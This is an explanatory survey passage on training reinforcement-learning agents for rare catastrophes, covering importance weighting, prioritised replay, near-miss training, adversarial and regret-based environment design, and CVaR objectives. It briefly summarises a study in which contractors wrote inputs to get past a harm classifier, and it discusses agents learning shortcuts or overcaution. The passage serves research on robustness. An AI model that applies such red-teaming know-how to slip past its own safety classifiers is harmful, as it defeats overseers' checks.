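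In one test, some positions of a robot arm carried a 5% risk of breaking a joint. Two standard policy-gradient methods remained stuck on poor policies for 10,000 simulator calls, although both could solve the task when nothing could break. ALOQ found a safe position that also reached the target. ALOQ's computing time grows with the cube of the number of simulations, so it is best suited to problems where each simulation takes a lot of computing and a few hundred are enough.

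### What happens without the correction

An agent trained without weights on a bridge with extra ice slows down whenever it sees frost, as in the section on designing simulated worlds. When the simulator raises the frequency of ice from one trip in 1,000 to one in five, importance sampling gives each icy trip a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005 and each other trip a weight of 0.999/0.8 = 1.249. With these weights, the share of icy trips among frosty ones falls from 71% to about 1%, so the best policy is again to keep normal speed.

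*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) shows that omitting the correction matters when the agent's observations leave some doubt about which situation it is in. If they leave no doubt, the training frequencies don't affect the best action, provided that training includes every situation that occurs in reality. For example, an agent with a perfect river gauge should respond to a given reading in the same way whether floods occur at one in 1,000 crossings or one in two.

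For example, suppose there is no gauge and real floods come only once in 10,000 crossings. Crossing blind then returns about 10.5 on average, which is better than taking the long road. An agent that trains with floods on half its crossings and doesn't weight the returns sees an average of about −2,495, so it never crosses.

Sampling the uncertain feature at its natural frequency would fix the bias, but the agent would hardly ever see ice. Jiang and colleagues propose SAMPLR, which keeps the altered frequencies but replaces the outcomes the agent learns from. At each step, the program works out how likely ice would be in reality, given what the agent has observed so far. It draws a hidden state from those probabilities, simulates the agent's action from that state, and trains the agent on the result.

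When the agent chose its speed on a frosty trip, SAMPLR would thus simulate ice about 1% of the time. Once the wheels had slipped, the agent would know from its observations that the road was icy, and it could get plenty of practice at recovering from a skid. In tests on two tasks, SAMPLR learned robust policies where a similar method without the correction failed. It requires the natural probabilities and a simulator that can restart from any state.

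### When the weights explode

A single crossing needs only one weight, but the weight of a whole episode is the product of its steps' weights. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with a natural event probability of 0.001, and the simulator raises this probability to 0.5. Each step without the event has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998, so an episode with no events has a weight of 1.998¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

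In reality, 90% of episodes are uneventful, but the simulator would produce an uneventful episode only about once in 10³⁰ attempts. A typical simulated episode has around 50 events and a weight of about 10⁻¹²⁰. The estimate is still correct on average, but only because of episodes that the program will never generate, so in any practical run the estimate will be close to zero.

A proposal with a lower event rate avoids most of this problem. At 0.01 per step, 63% of episodes contain at least one event, and an uneventful episode has a weight of only about 2.5. A rate that works for one crossing can fail badly on a long journey, so the designer should consider the number of events per episode.

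REASA partly avoids the problem because the simple update above uses only one step's weight, and the value estimate for the next state replaces the rest of the episode. Products of weights appear again when the algorithm spreads corrections over earlier states. OFFER uses the full product. According to Paul and colleagues, it assumes that the environment variable affects only the initial state, because its estimates become unstable otherwise.

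Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, ran into the same difficulty when training agents to withstand tampered observations. Their program takes ordinary episodes and uses weights to estimate how the agent would have done under attack. They found several ways to keep the weights under control:

- Weight each reward only by the steps that led up to it, since later steps can't affect it.
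- Divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of samples. This adds some bias, which disappears as the sample grows.
- Cap very large weights.
- Compute the estimate over short stretches of an episode.
- Start with weak attacks and strengthen them gradually, so that the two distributions never differ too much.

Capping the weights needs particular care with rare disasters. When a simulator produces floods more often than they really occur, uneventful episodes get the largest weights, so a cap makes the environment look more dangerous than it is.

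Language models also make long chains of random choices. Yang and colleagues study rare failures of language-model agents. They build their proposal distribution by altering the model's own parameters, and they include a term in the training objective that keeps the importance weights stable. In the settings that were easiest to check, their estimates for events rarer than one in ten million needed on average over 800 times less computing than natural sampling.

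Weights can also fail on a single step if the proposal samples one kind of event far less often than it really occurs. Suppose rain causes nine floods in every 10,000 crossings and a dam release causes one. A designer thinking only of rain simulates rain floods in half of all crossings and dam floods in one in a million. A run of 10,000 simulated crossings then has a 99% chance of containing no dam flood, in which case the estimated loss is about 4.5, with a misleadingly small estimated error. In the remaining 1% of runs, there is usually one dam flood, whose weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 54.5. The average over many runs is the correct value, 5, but almost every run underestimates the loss.

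With continuous quantities such as wind speed, the variance can even be infinite. Lorek and colleagues constrain their proposal to prevent this, but warn that finite variance doesn't guarantee a stable estimate from a limited number of samples. A simple precaution is to draw some of the samples, say 10%, from the natural distribution. The proposal then gives every situation at least a tenth of its natural probability, so no single-step weight can exceed 10.

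### When the true probabilities are unknown

The weights contain p(x), so an error in the natural probability causes an error in the estimate. If the designer believes that floods occur once in 1,000 crossings but the true rate is once in 10,000, the estimated flood loss is 5 instead of 0.5. More simulation would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The error would also change the best decision for an agent without a gauge.

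Frank and colleagues suggest that a program could learn the true probabilities from data, but expect this to be difficult in practice. It may be manageable for floods, because the program could learn their probability from a record of river levels, without any vehicle having to cross the bridge.

When data are limited, a designer can average over the values that remain plausible. Paul and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm whose joint friction was unknown and whose joints could break under too much torque. They ran trials with a simple policy to work out which friction levels were plausible, then used ALOQ to find the best torque across all of them. The resulting policy had an average cost of 19.8, compared with 28.8 for the policy optimized for the single most likely friction level. Very high costs occurred in 0.2% of cases, down from 4.2%. The single-friction policy did slightly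 better in many ordinary cases but made no allowance for error in the friction estimate.

### Why large networks can ignore the weights

Even correct weights may not change what a large neural network learns. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs. They weighted the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, differently for the two classes, at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. The same happened with a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning.

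The effect fades because weights determine which examples a model gets wrong when it can't get them all right, and a network that can classify every training example correctly doesn't face that trade-off. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this fading theoretically. In the simplest case, a linear classifier ends up with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. That boundary depends only on where the examples lie. Giving one example a weight of 256 is like including 256 copies of it, and the copies don't move the boundary.

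Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that importance weights lose their effect because of the usual cross-entropy loss, not the size of the network. Let m be the margin, which measures how firmly the classifier gets an example right. With cross-entropy, the loss on a correct example shrinks roughly as e⁻ᵐ. A weight w then has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln w, because we⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − ln w). A weight of 256 reduces the margin by only 5.5, which becomes negligible as training pushes the margins toward infinity. If the loss shrinks as 1/m instead, a weight of 256 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 256, which never becomes negligible.

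In their experiments, a weighted loss of this second kind beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. Their theory also suggests using larger weights than the standard ones. In the case they analyse, the right weight is about the cube of the class imbalance.

Weighting the ordinary loss may still be worthwhile if training stops early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten each. Without weighting, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weighting, it had made balanced progress on all four by about step 70. Their simplified mathematical model reproduces this pattern, and in that model the weighted and unweighted networks eventually reach the same solution.

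Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect of weighting examples, but the strength of the penalty then determines how much the weights count, which is an odd way to set their influence. They also found that removing examples of one class did change the predictions. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting when only the last layer of a network is retrained, which leaves too few adjustable parameters to fit every example.

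All of these experiments used fixed sets of labelled examples. An agent in a simulator can keep getting new trips, so it can't memorise them all, and two frosty trips that look identical may end differently. It therefore still faces trade-offs, and weights should have more effect. Weights are more likely to have little effect when an agent trains repeatedly on a fixed store of old episodes. Byrd and Lipton mislabelled 5% of their images to create conflicts between similar examples, but the weights still had little effect, apparently because the network memorised the wrong labels too.

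### Guided sampling for robots

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, apply many of these ideas to robots. They record where the current policy fails and train a small network to score how risky a new scenario is. The proposal distribution favours high-risk scenarios but reserves a share of samples for the rest. Ideally, it would sample each scenario in proportion to its probability times the size of its gradient, much as OFFER does. The risk score is easier to compute but is an imperfect substitute, because some failures are unavoidable and the policy can't learn from them.

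The program corrects for the altered frequencies by drawing training examples from the collected scenarios in proportion to p/q. The correction is only approximate because the program can't draw scenarios it never collected. Training on the drawn examples produces a specialist policy. At run time, a switch uses the risk score to choose between the specialist and the original policy, which stays unchanged.

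The table gives failure rates as percentages. The comparison policy had extra training on randomly chosen scenarios and used the same kind of switch. For the first two tasks, which had several rounds of training, the figures for guided scenarios are the best from the rounds that both methods completed.

| Task | Original policy | Random scenarios | Guided scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated four-legged robot on rough ground | 0.0358 | 0.0338 | 0.0248 |
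| Simulated arm under sudden pushes | 5.84 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| LIBERO, simulated household tasks | 1.87 | 1.68 | 1.40 |
| RoboTwin, simulated two-armed tasks | 14.40 | 14.00 | 13.30 |
| Real arm moving a banana | 11.15 | 8.53 | 3.72 |

Guided sampling did better in all five, but the evidence is uneven. On LIBERO, the difference from random scenarios could be due to chance. The largest gain, on the real arm, is based on 50 weighted trials with an effective sample size of 12.44. Effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², estimates how many equally weighted trials would give the same information. It is a rough guide because it doesn't depend on what the trials are meant to measure. A hundred bridge crossings with floods half the time have an effective sample size of about 50, yet they estimate the flood loss as well as 100,000 crossings with floods at their natural rate.

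He and colleagues didn't test the effect of the correction separately, so the gains may come mainly from better scenarios. The correction evidently didn't preserve all of the policy's ordinary skill. Without the switch, the specialist failed more often than the original policy on both LIBERO (2.13%) and RoboTwin (16.30%).

A small experiment suggests why. They trained classifiers on two sets of 110 examples, each with ten rare cases and 100 ordinary ones. The first set repeated a single type of rare case but covered ten types of ordinary case, and the second did the reverse. On the nine types of rare case missing from the first set, classifiers trained on the second set were 77% accurate, compared with 45% for those trained on the first. On ordinary cases, they were 71% accurate, compared with 92%. Weighting changes how much each example counts, but it can't add types of example that a set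 lacks.

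## Choosing which situations to train on

Importance sampling requires the natural probability of a rare event, which is often unknown. For example, there is no reliable figure for how often a van reverses out of an alley in fog while a cyclist is passing. A training program can still give the agent more practice at such events by selecting them using other signs, such as a badly wrong prediction or a narrow escape. It can take them from the agent's past experience or search for new ones.

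### Replaying surprising experience

Many agents store past steps and learn from each one several times, a technique called experience replay. In the basic version, the program draws stored steps uniformly at random, so if one in 1,000 stored crossings involves a flood, one in 1,000 replayed crossings will too, on average.

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2016) changed the draw in *Prioritized Experience Replay*. Their program favours steps with a large TD error δ, the gap between the value the agent expected and what the step actually brought. It replays step i with probability

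P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α, where pᵢ = |δᵢ| + c.

The small constant c gives every step some chance of replay. The exponent α sets how much the errors affect that chance, and α = 0 makes the draw uniform.

Suppose the memory holds 999 dry crossings and one flood, and the agent values the bridge at its true average of 5.989. Each dry crossing has an error of about 5, and the flood has an error of about 5,006. If we ignore c, the flood gets half of all replays when α is 1 and about 6% when α is 0.6.

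To correct for the altered frequencies, the program multiplies each update by the weight

wᵢ = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β,

where N is the number of steps in the memory. With β = 1, the correction is complete. In the example with α = 1, the flood gets a weight of 0.002 and each dry crossing 1.998, which are the same weights as for a simulator that floods half of all crossings. But here the designer doesn't need to know how often the river floods, because the weights restore the frequencies in the memory. If the memory happens to hold two floods per 1,000 crossings, the agent learns as if that were the true rate. Schaul and colleagues start with a smaller β and raise it to 1 by the end of training, when bias matters most.

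Replay can't add variety, because a flood replayed 500 times has the same needle and the same weather each time. Replay also favours outcomes that the agent cannot predict. Without a gauge, the agent can't predict floods however often it replays them, so they would keep taking up half of the training without teaching it much more.

*Multi-Head Attention Deep Q-Network with Prioritized Experience Replay for UAV Path Planning* reports a final collision rate of 3% for drones trained with prioritised replay, compared with 10% for a plain baseline. The drones with prioritised replay also used an attention mechanism, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from prioritised replay.

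### A separate store for failures

A memory of fixed size has to drop old steps to make room for new ones, and the program can't replay a failure it has deleted, however high its priority was. An agent that overlooks one high gauge reading in ten fails once in 10,000 trips, so a memory of its last 5,000 trips has a 61% chance of containing no failures.

One solution is to store failures separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) does this for a simulated four-legged robot. A robot's fall often begins several steps earlier, with a scuffed foot or a poor recovery, so the method uses a safety critic, a network trained to estimate the probability that the robot will stay up for the next H steps. A filter uses this estimate to make small corrections to the robot's actions.

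The program labels each recorded state 1 if no fall followed within H steps and 0 otherwise. A state labeled 0 that came n steps before the fall gets a weight of γⁿ, where γ is at most 1, because earlier states are less certain to have been dangerous already. If γ were 0.9, a state five steps before the fall would count 59% as much as the fall itself.

Safe and unsafe states go into separate stores, and every training batch takes a fixed share from each. If 75% are safe, a batch of 256 always contains 64 unsafe states, even when the robot has almost stopped falling. With a single store, batches would gradually fill up with safe states, and the critic could lose what it had learned about how earlier falls began.

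Ju and colleagues expect the second store to help keep the critic's estimates calibrated. It should stop the critic from drifting toward predicting that everything is safe, but a fixed share of failures makes danger look more common than it is. On the icy bridge, a critic trained on equal numbers of icy and ice-free trips would estimate a 91% chance of ice on a frosty trip, when the actual chance is about 1%.

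Failure labels can also go out of date. The robot may now be able to recover from a stumble that made it fall early in training, but the label still marks that state as unsafe.

In simulation, the full method had higher success rates than ordinary training with randomised conditions, and its returns were competitive. A longer horizon H gave earlier warning of falls, but it made the critic harder to train and sometimes too conservative in unfamiliar conditions.

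### What a near miss adds

A crash shows the agent an action that failed, but not which other action would have worked, if any. A near miss shows it the same kind of danger and a response that got it out.

Some training methods score each attempt against the average, so the agent learns only from situations where its attempts earn different rewards. Suppose a car meets the same aggressive cut-in eight times and crashes every time, for a reward of 0. Every attempt equals the average, so training doesn't make any action more or less likely. If the car escapes in one of the eight attempts, for a reward of 1, subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the escape a score of about +2.6 and each crash about −0.4. Training then makes the actions that led to the escape more likely and those that led to the crashes less likely.

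Near misses are also much easier to collect. In simulated tests, they are a thousand times more common than crashes, according to Henry Liu, co-author of the articles on the curse of rarity, who is quoted in *Self-driving cars*, a University of Michigan Engineering news release about a 2026 study in *Nature Communications*.

Liu also describes a "seesaw problem", in which engineers train the vehicle on variations of a weakness, but later another side of the same problem appears, or an entirely new one. Because a network shares parameters between situations, training the delivery agent on gauges whose needles fall as the river rises might weaken its response to ordinary gauges. Crash data alone would do little to prevent this, because they contain only situations the agent got wrong. Near misses presumably help because they include dangerous situations the agent can already just barely handle,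 an ability that further training should preserve.

The study combined near misses with crashes, and a University of Michigan Engineering release reports a 90% improvement in safety performance in tests at the university's Mcity facility. The release gives no metric or baseline, and one caption says "up to 90%". The baseline could be the vehicle before the extra training or a vehicle trained on crashes alone, and only the second comparison would show what near misses add.

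Some researchers generate near misses on purpose. In *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024), the simulated cars around the agent learn to cause near misses instead of collisions, and they adjust their attacks to the agent's ability. The idea comes from the view in educational psychology that a learner does well with a slightly more capable partner. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) proposes a broader research programme that would use crash statistics and models of different drivers to generate near misses.

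An agent learns the right behavior from a near miss only if its own response prevented the accident. Suppose the agent ignores a high reading, crosses as the water rises and reaches the far bank with seconds to spare. It earns 11 points, one more than it would have earned on the long road, so ordinary training makes it more likely to take the same risk again. World Engine's reward partly avoids this by giving a car fewer points when it comes within a second of a collision.

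### Picking out hard episodes early

Near misses and failures both become harder to find as the agent improves. Amirloo Abolfathi, Yadmellat and colleagues (2021), in *CoachNet*, reduce the cost of finding them by predicting which episodes will go badly. Their program lets the agent take a few steps, estimates the probability f that it will fail later, and decides whether to continue. It accepts the episode with probability

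min(f^α + μ, 1).

Here α adjusts for predictions that are generally too high or too low, and μ gives easy episodes some chance of acceptance. If α is 1 and μ is 0.1, the program always continues an episode whose predicted probability of failure is 0.9, and it continues one whose predicted probability is 0.05 about 15% of the time. This randomness protects against errors in the predictor and keeps the agent from training on only a few kinds of episode.

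Amirloo Abolfathi and colleagues tested the method on three simulated walking and running robots. CoachNet estimated each episode's probability of failure from its first five states and how long the agent had been trained. The estimates averaged 0.84 to 0.97 for episodes that ended in failure and 0.14 to 0.25 for those that didn't. A simpler network that didn't first predict the robot's future states was much worse at distinguishing the two groups. Agents trained on the selected episodes had higher average rewards and fewer failures than agents trained on the same number of samples from ordinary episodes.

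Rejecting easy episodes early can save many steps when most episodes are easy. If floods come once in 1,000 trips and a trip lasts 1,000 steps, the agent needs about a million steps to meet one flood. If the program can reject dry trips after five steps, the agent needs about 6,000. But this works only if the opening steps contain a sign of the danger, such as the reading on a gauge near the start. The program could not use them to predict that a child will run into the road ten minutes later.

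CoachNet also has no way to find an event that the simulator doesn't produce. For that, the program has to search.

### Searching for catastrophes

AI alignment researchers have described an idealised way to search for events that must never happen. It requires a judge that can tell whether a transcript (a full record of what the agent observed and did) is catastrophic. Before each real episode, the program does the following:

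1. It runs the agent in every possible environment.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, it adds that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, trains the agent and starts the search again.
3. If none is catastrophic, the real episode begins.

This procedure must end if some available policy never causes a catastrophe and the agent can learn such a policy after a limited number of mistakes. Each catastrophic transcript counts as a mistake. For example, if the agent chooses among 1,000 policies, at least one of them safe, and discards a policy after its first catastrophe, it can make at most 999 mistakes before it reaches a safe one. The total number of searches is therefore at most the number of mistakes plus, for each real episode, one search that finds no catastrophe.

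This argument doesn't depend on the natural probability of the catastrophe. The search can find a flood that comes once in a billion trips as easily as one that comes every week.

The assumption that a safe policy exists is a strong one, because if the environment can do anything, such as drop a meteorite on the agent, no policy is safe. The judge should therefore mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have been able to cope.

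The larger problem is how long the search takes. If an episode has 20 steps and the environment can produce any of ten observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to go through them once, and the program has to repeat the search after every failure it finds.

The usual substitute is an adversary, a second program that controls the environment and is trained to make the agent fail. In the simplest version, the two play a set number of rounds before each real episode. The adversary gains a point for each catastrophe and loses a point for each round without one, and the agent trains on every catastrophe. The real episode begins once the adversary has failed in every round. This method is practical, but it no longer provides a guarantee, because the real environment may still produce a catastrophe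 that the adversary couldn't find.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried the approach with human adversaries in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. They trained a classifier to block story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. Contractors wrote examples designed to get past it, and the researchers trained it further on the ones that succeeded. This roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the help of a software tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier did no worse on ordinary text, but contractors could still find failures in under an hour.

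### Why regret is a better target than difficulty

An adversary that gains whenever the agent loses can easily win by making the task impossible. In the bridge world, it could flood both roads. The agent would lose 5,000 whatever it did and would learn nothing.

Regret avoids this problem. An agent's regret in a world is the best return any policy could achieve there, minus the agent's return. The table gives the regret of an agent that always crosses the bridge.

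| World | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge dry | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Bridge flooded, long road open | 10 | −5,000 | 5,010 |
| Both roads flooded | −5,000 | −5,000 | 0 |

An adversary that maximizes regret selects the flood from which the agent can learn something, whereas one that uses only the agent's return has no basis for choosing between the two floods.

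Regret also reveals when an agent has become too cautious. An agent that has learned never to cross earns 10 in both of the first two worlds. No policy has a better worst case when the bridge may flood, so an adversary that chooses worlds by return alone cannot improve the agent further. But the agent's regret is 1 when the bridge is dry and 0 when it is flooded. An adversary that chooses worlds by regret therefore starts to choose dry days, and the agent can reduce its regret to zero in both worlds only by reading the gauge.

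In practice, nobody knows the best achievable return in a newly generated world. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to estimate it. The method, PAIRED, trains two agents and an environment generator, and uses the second agent's return as the estimate. The generator's reward is the second agent's return minus the first agent's, and the second agent is also trained to increase this difference. An impossible world gives the generator no reward because both agents fail. When the first agent masters one kind of world, the difference shrinks and the generator has to find another kind. The estimate is too low when a world has a solution that neither agent has found.

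*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a successor called ACCEL, which makes small edits to worlds with high estimated regret and keeps the promising results. These edits could turn a dry bridge world into a flooded one, even if random generation almost never produced a flood.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared regret-based methods with random sampling in their grid worlds, where a mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese. They prove that an agent that nearly maximises its average return can follow such a shortcut, but one with nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret cannot, however rare the levels that separate the shortcut from the real goal. In the experiments, the regret-based methods resisted the shortcut better than random sampling, though not in every case.

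Estimates of regret can be poor, however. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) found that the usual approximations tracked how often the agent succeeded rather than its true regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. The paper instead scores each level as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is zero for levels the agent always or never solves and highest, at 0.25, for levels it solves half the time. This would work badly for a rare event inside an otherwise easy level, because a level that the agent fails once in 1,000 attempts scores only about 0.001. The designer would have to make the flood a fixed feature of some levels, so that it happens on every attempt at them.

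Even exact regret doesn't depend on how common an event is. If floods come once in 10,000 crossings and the agent has no gauge, always crossing is better on average than never crossing. But always crossing has a regret of 5,010 on a flood day, while never crossing has a regret of only 1 on a dry day. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret therefore crosses about once in 5,011 trips, and it would do the same if floods came once in a million. Minimizing worst-case regret removes needless caution only when the agent can tell the situations apart.

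For driving, *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the best achievable return with the return of a fixed reference planner. The method takes the system's existing model for predicting other road users and trains a version of it to attack. In each scene, one or two nearby vehicles attack while the others drive normally. To work out how much each attacker contributed, the program reruns the scene with that vehicle driving normally and compares the results.

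The program then measures how much worse the planner in training does than the reference planner under the same attack. If a collision is unavoidable, both crash and the difference is about zero. But the difference is also about zero when both crash in a solvable scene, so the measure can miss the skills that the reference planner lacks. Scores are highest for scenes where the planner in training has become worse than the older reference planner, which makes the measure partly a defence against the seesaw problem.

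### A driving agent and its attacker

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) tests an adversary of the more usual kind, which tries to reduce the agent's return. The method, ADV-0, starts from recorded traffic scenes in a simulator. A network trained on ordinary traffic proposes several paths for another road user, and the program chooses one to use against the agent. The ideal attack would follow the distribution

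P*(Y | X) = P(Y | X) exp(−J(π, Y)/τ) / Z.

X is the scene, Y is the other road user's path, P(Y | X) is the path's probability in ordinary traffic, and J is the return of policy π when it meets that path. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A lower temperature τ makes the attacker favour harmful paths more strongly. Suppose one path has a natural probability of 90% and gives the agent a return of 50, while another has a natural probability of 10% and gives it a return of 40. The attacker chooses the second, more harmful path 23% of the time when τ = 10 and almost every time when τ = 1.

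The program estimates the return for each proposed path by comparing its geometry with that of the agent's recent paths through the same scene, because running a full simulation for every path would take too long. In a check against 12,800 full simulations, these estimates ranked pairs of attacks correctly 80% of the time.

The program also trains the attacker, by taking pairs of clearly different paths from each scene and teaching the network to prefer the one that lowers the agent's return more, with a penalty for moving too far from ordinary traffic. The attacker and agent train in turns, so the attacker can adapt as the agent's weaknesses change. Earlier attackers were generally trained only to cause collisions, but this one is trained to lower the agent's total return, so it also finds scenes in which the agent stalls at a junction or strays from its route.

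The researchers trained agents with six reinforcement-learning algorithms, five times each, and tested them in recorded traffic and against four kinds of attacker. CAT is an earlier adversarial training method. The table gives crash rates and the average share of the route completed, as percentages.

| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, ADV-0's attacker | Crashes, hand-written attacker | Crashes, average of five tests | Route completed |
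|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 21.7 | 24.0 | 71.0 |
| ADV-0 without attacker learning | 16.7 | 31.7 | 23.9 | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 26.1 | 27.9 | 67.6 |
| Hand-written attacker | 20.1 | 33.1 | 27.9 | 28.7 | 65.0 |
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9 | 37.4 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 64.4 |

ADV-0 reduced the average crash rate by a quarter compared with training on recorded traffic alone. The agents also completed more of their routes, so they didn't avoid crashes by making less progress. The gain from letting the attacker learn was 1.8 percentage points on average, which is small compared with the variation between training runs, but it appeared in all five tests.

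The hand-written attacker illustrates why difficulty is a poor target. In a separate test, it made a trained agent crash in 69.6% of scenes, compared with 40.7% for ADV-0's attacker. Yet agents trained against it did worse than ADV-0's agents in every test, including the one against the hand-written attacker. Agents also learned less when the temperature (τ) was so low that the program always chose the most harmful path, probably because the attacks overwhelmed them early on. At τ = 5, the attacks were little better than random variation. The best value was 0.1.

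The researchers also selected dangerous scenes from real driving logs, such as those with less than 0.4 seconds to a collision, and tested the agents on them without further training. When other traffic could react, agents trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of scenes, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for training on recorded traffic alone. A lower near-miss rate could reflect more crashes, since crashes don't count as near misses, but the average shortest time to collision also rose from 0.59 seconds with recorded traffic alone to 0.99 seconds with ADV-0. When other traffic couldn't react, agents trained against the hand-written attacker had a slightly longer average time than those trained with ADV-0, although the difference was well within the variation.

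ADV-0 also comes with a theorem that gives a lower bound on the agent's return in real traffic. The bound is the return under attack minus a penalty,

√2 γ V_max / (1 − γ) × √E[KL],

where γ is the discount factor, V_max is the highest possible value and the KL term measures how far the attacker has moved from ordinary traffic. With a common discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is larger than V_max as soon as the average divergence passes about 0.00005. An attacker that has learned anything useful will probably exceed that, so the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

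These agents are still far from ready for the road. Even the best crashed in about 16% of the recorded scenes, and they were all tested in a single simulator. They also received the positions of other road users in a convenient form, and the researchers expect the method to be difficult to extend to camera images.

### When the agent becomes too cautious

Every method in this section changes how often the agent encounters danger, and an agent that encounters it too often may come to expect it everywhere. Liu and Feng point out that a self-driving car that overestimates how often other drivers do something dangerous will be too conservative, while one that underestimates it may fail unexpectedly.

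As in the example of frost on the bridge, changing how often situations appear in training does harm when the agent can't be sure from its observations which situation it is in. Replay weights can correct for this because we can calculate how much more often each step was replayed. When an adversary invents new situations, this correction usually isn't possible because nobody knows how often those situations would occur in reality.

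Some methods gradually return to ordinary experience. CoachNet raises μ to 1 during training, so the program accepts every episode by the end. This removes the bias from recent training but also brings back the original shortage of failures, and a long final phase could weaken the response to a flood. Amirloo Abolfathi and colleagues considered using importance weights instead but judged that they required too much computation for problems with continuous states.

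Others limit how far the policy can move. Nie and colleagues warn that standard adversarial training can make a planner too conservative in normal traffic, so, much as World Engine does, they penalise large departures from the reference planner and include ordinary scenes alongside the attacks. The penalty is a drawback when the reference planner's habit needs to change. A planner that always crosses the bridge must change its behaviour a lot when the gauge reads high, but hardly at all when it reads low. A limit on the average change could allow this because high readings are rare, but a strict limit on every decision would keep the agent crossing the bridge.

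## Training objectives that count the worst outcomes

Sampling methods change how often an agent meets a rare event. Designers also have to decide how much each outcome should count. The usual objective, the average return, weights each outcome by its probability. Other objectives give the worst outcomes more weight or set a limit on them.

### When the average is enough

An agent that knows how often the river floods doesn't need a special objective to avoid a bridge without a gauge. Crossing blind returns 5.989 on average and the long road returns 10, so maximising the average return is enough. If an agent crosses anyway because its first 1,000 crossings were dry, its objective is reasonable but it has underestimated how often the river floods.

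A different objective wouldn't help that agent, because even the worst crossing on its record returned 11.

The choice of objective matters when the estimates are good but maximising the average return means taking a gamble that the operator dislikes. Suppose the penalty for a flood is 500 instead of 5,000. Blind crossing then returns 0.999 × 11 − 0.001 × 500 = 10.489 on average, so an agent that maximises the average and has no gauge will cross every time.

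### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, define it as

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_x(R) dx.

VaR_x, the value at risk, is the highest return among the worst fraction x of outcomes. At α = 1, CVaR is the average return over all outcomes.

With the original flood, the worst 1% of blind crossings consists of the 0.1% that flood and another 0.9% that stay dry. Their average score is (0.001 × −5,000 + 0.009 × 11) / 0.01, or about −490, compared with 10 for the long road and 10.9 for reading the gauge. If a flood scores only −500, blind crossing scores about −40, so an agent that maximises CVaR at the 1% level still takes the long road when it has no gauge. It would cross only if α were above about 51%.

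A common shorthand for CVaR is the average of all returns at or below VaR_α. This works when returns vary continuously, but it fails in the bridge example. VaR at the 1% level is 11 there, and every trip returns 11 or less, so the shorthand averages all trips and gives the ordinary mean, 5.989.

### Worst cases and limits on failure

Worst-case optimisation ignores probabilities and picks the policy whose worst possible return is highest. An agent trained this way would avoid the bridge even if floods came once in a billion trips. It would also have no reason to learn to read the gauge, since never crossing has the same worst case. In practice, researchers often train against an adversary instead, and Mead and colleagues point out that it is hard to say how risk-averse the agent then becomes.

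A designer can also keep the average return as the objective and add a limit. An expected-cost constraint records harm separately as a cost and caps the average cost. A chance constraint caps the probability of failure. The table shows what an agent without a gauge would do if a flood cost 500. In the last two rows, the agent maximises the average return within the limit.

| Objective | Always cross | Long road | Agent's choice |
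|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 10.489 | 10 | Always cross |
| CVaR at the 1% level | −40.1 | 10 | Long road |
| Worst-case return | −500 | 10 | Long road |
| Average flood cost of at most 1 per trip | 0.5 | 0 | Always cross |
| Flood probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per trip | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | Cross on one trip in ten |

How often the agent crosses depends largely on the limits. Lowering the cost limit from 1 to 0.1 would reduce crossings to one trip in five, and raising the permitted flood probability to one in 1,000 would let the agent cross every time. It also depends on whether the limit covers one trip or many. An agent that always crosses has a 22% chance of at least one flood in 250 trips, so a limit of 1% for the whole series would allow it only about ten crossings. The chance constraint also does not account for the size of the loss.

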